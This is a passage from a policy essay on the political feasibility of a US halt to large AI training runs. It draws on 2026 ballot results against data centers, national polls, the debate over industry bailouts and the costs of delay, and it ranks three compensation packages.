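In May, Saunders wrote that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet organized against it. By September they had organized, mostly in state capitals and county commissions, and mostly over electricity bills.

The November votes confirmed how strong that opposition was. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data-center construction, and only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to press reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. National politicians also noticed the results. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) quotes Senator Edward Markey's prediction that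 technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply paper for all the subpoenas.

These votes are poor evidence of support for a training halt. Measures reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organized, so the 41 communities aren't representative of the country. Their voters were also deciding about land, noise and power bills. If a training ban let data centers switch to inference, those communities would still have the same buildings, using about as much electricity as before.

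National polls come closer to the question. The Associated Press and the research center NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

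*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many to keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave high priority to competing with China. Competition with China, the White House's main argument against slowing down, therefore seems to persuade fewer voters than protecting jobs does.

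The September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A two-year ban on large training runs could fit that preference if people could keep using the models they already have, but its opponents would surely call it a shutdown.

Neither party could count on winning votes with such a bill. In the NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Distrust of politicians is another reason to give the money to workers through rules that leave officials little discretion.

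### The dispute over bailouts

Several writers on the American left want Congress to refuse any rescue of the AI industry. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue from the 2008 financial crisis. They say the Obama administration put Wall Street's stability first, limited its stimulus, and held almost nobody responsible. In their account, voters concluded that it had saved the bankers and left everyone else on their own, and the Democrats wasted a chance to build a lasting majority. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands.

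Both works are about a crash that companies bring on themselves. An owner who loses money because of a government order has a better claim to compensation than one who borrowed too much. But if a halt and a crash happened together, it would be hard to separate the losses each caused, and voters might see every payment as a reward for reckless investment.

Governments can rescue companies without giving them cash. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company money or guarantee its debts, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The paper classes a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as covert, because it would write many of the AI industry's preferred energy policies into law. That is a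 broad use of "bailout", since easier permits can also help solvent companies and electricity customers.

Block's distinction raises a problem for even the cheapest way to compensate for a halt. Critics could call the labs' protection from new competitors a covert bailout, even if no company received a dollar. The levy on AI chips would be a good answer to them.

The argument for compensating investors is that those who expect to lose trillions will block any halt that doesn't pay them. The evidence from coal phase-outs is mixed. Germany paid its coal companies partly to avoid lawsuits, while the Netherlands mostly gave owners time instead of money.

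Even if investors can block a halt, an affordable payment wouldn't win them over. The $20 billion chip purchase in the worked example equals 0.1% of the $20 trillion that McCluskey expects shareholders to lose, and most shareholders would receive none of it. The terms of the halt matter more to them. A short halt that had a fixed end and also bound their competitors would cost them less than an open-ended one, and hyperscalers might even gain.

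### Whether waiting makes a halt harder to buy

The most direct cost of delay is that there are more chips to pay for. The worked example puts the price of a million H100 equivalents, about a sixth of what the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, at $20 billion. If their computing power quadrupled in a year and the price of each unit fell by 23%, the same share would cost

$20 billion × 4 × 0.77 = about $62 billion.

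Delay would also make the package for workers and towns larger, but it would increase the revenue from a levy on chips too. Delay is therefore most harmful to the version that includes buying hardware.

More people would also gain a stake in continued growth. Each new data-center campus gives another county a reason to defend the industry, and each new loan puts more savings at risk. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer note that this summer the US Securities and Exchange Commission signaled that it would exempt some data-center debt from important rules. That makes it easier to package the debt and sell it to investors throughout the financial system.

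Some observers think companies would welcome an excuse to spend less. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so labs would gain by slowing down together. The essay proposes that the United States and China each limit the gigawatts of new data centers they build. It predicts that share prices would fall, but argues that a managed correction now is better than a worse one after the industry has borrowed more.

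MacCarthy and Klaus make a similar case, with some evidence that customers don't need ever larger models. Spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. They also cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who said the backlash against data centers "might save them from themselves." If the industry could support only 100 new data centers but planned 1,000, a limit would prevent 900 bad investments.

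That argument applies much better to companies that buy chips than to companies that sell them, such as Nvidia, which gains nothing when its customers agree to buy less. It also isn't certain that labs could support themselves with their existing models, since MacCarthy and Klaus themselves report that businesses are turning to cheaper open models and restricting employees' use of expensive ones.

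A crash could make a halt cheaper by lowering the value of chips and the profits that owners could claim to have lost. Spain found it easier to close mines that were already failing. But Congress would then face pressure to rescue the industry and restart construction, and voters who had just lost their savings might not accept another shock. Waiting for a crash is also risky because any danger from continued training would grow in the meantime. On balance, acting earlier looks better, although it would mean asking investors to give up profits they still expect.

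### Which version could win the most support

No pollster has asked voters to choose among the three packages, so this ranking relies on the polls, the coal studies and each group's interests.

| Rank | Package | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 2: legal minimum plus workers, towns and electricity customers ($7.2 billion) | Most voters who want slower AI; affected counties; perhaps the building trades | Chip makers; some chip owners, who would pay the levy |
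| 2 | Version 1: legal minimum ($1.5 billion) | Critics of bailouts; legislators who want to spend as little as possible | Chip makers; building trades; affected counties |
| 3 | Version 3: version 2 plus a chip purchase ($27 billion) | Owners who want to sell; people who want the chips under public control | Critics of bailouts in both parties; taxpayers worried about the cost |

The second version comes first because the people it pays are sympathetic, already organized and cheap to compensate. Its levy of 6 cents an hour would raise about $3.7 billion a year, less than half a percent of what the five largest hyperscalers planned to invest this year. The hyperscalers would object, but one that expected to save money from a coordinated halt might decide the levy was worth paying.

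The first version is simpler and gives critics fewer payments to attack. It might do better than the second in a Congress determined to avoid new spending. But electricians and county officials would join the companies in opposing it, and they would attract far more public sympathy than a chip maker.

The third version would probably be the least popular, since paying chip owners $20 billion would draw comparisons to the 2008 bailouts and win the consent of only a few of them. It could still be the right choice if a rival country refused to join a halt until it saw chips destroyed. Congress could then vote on the purchase separately, as part of the agreement with that country, so that its unpopularity wouldn't put the workers' payments at risk.
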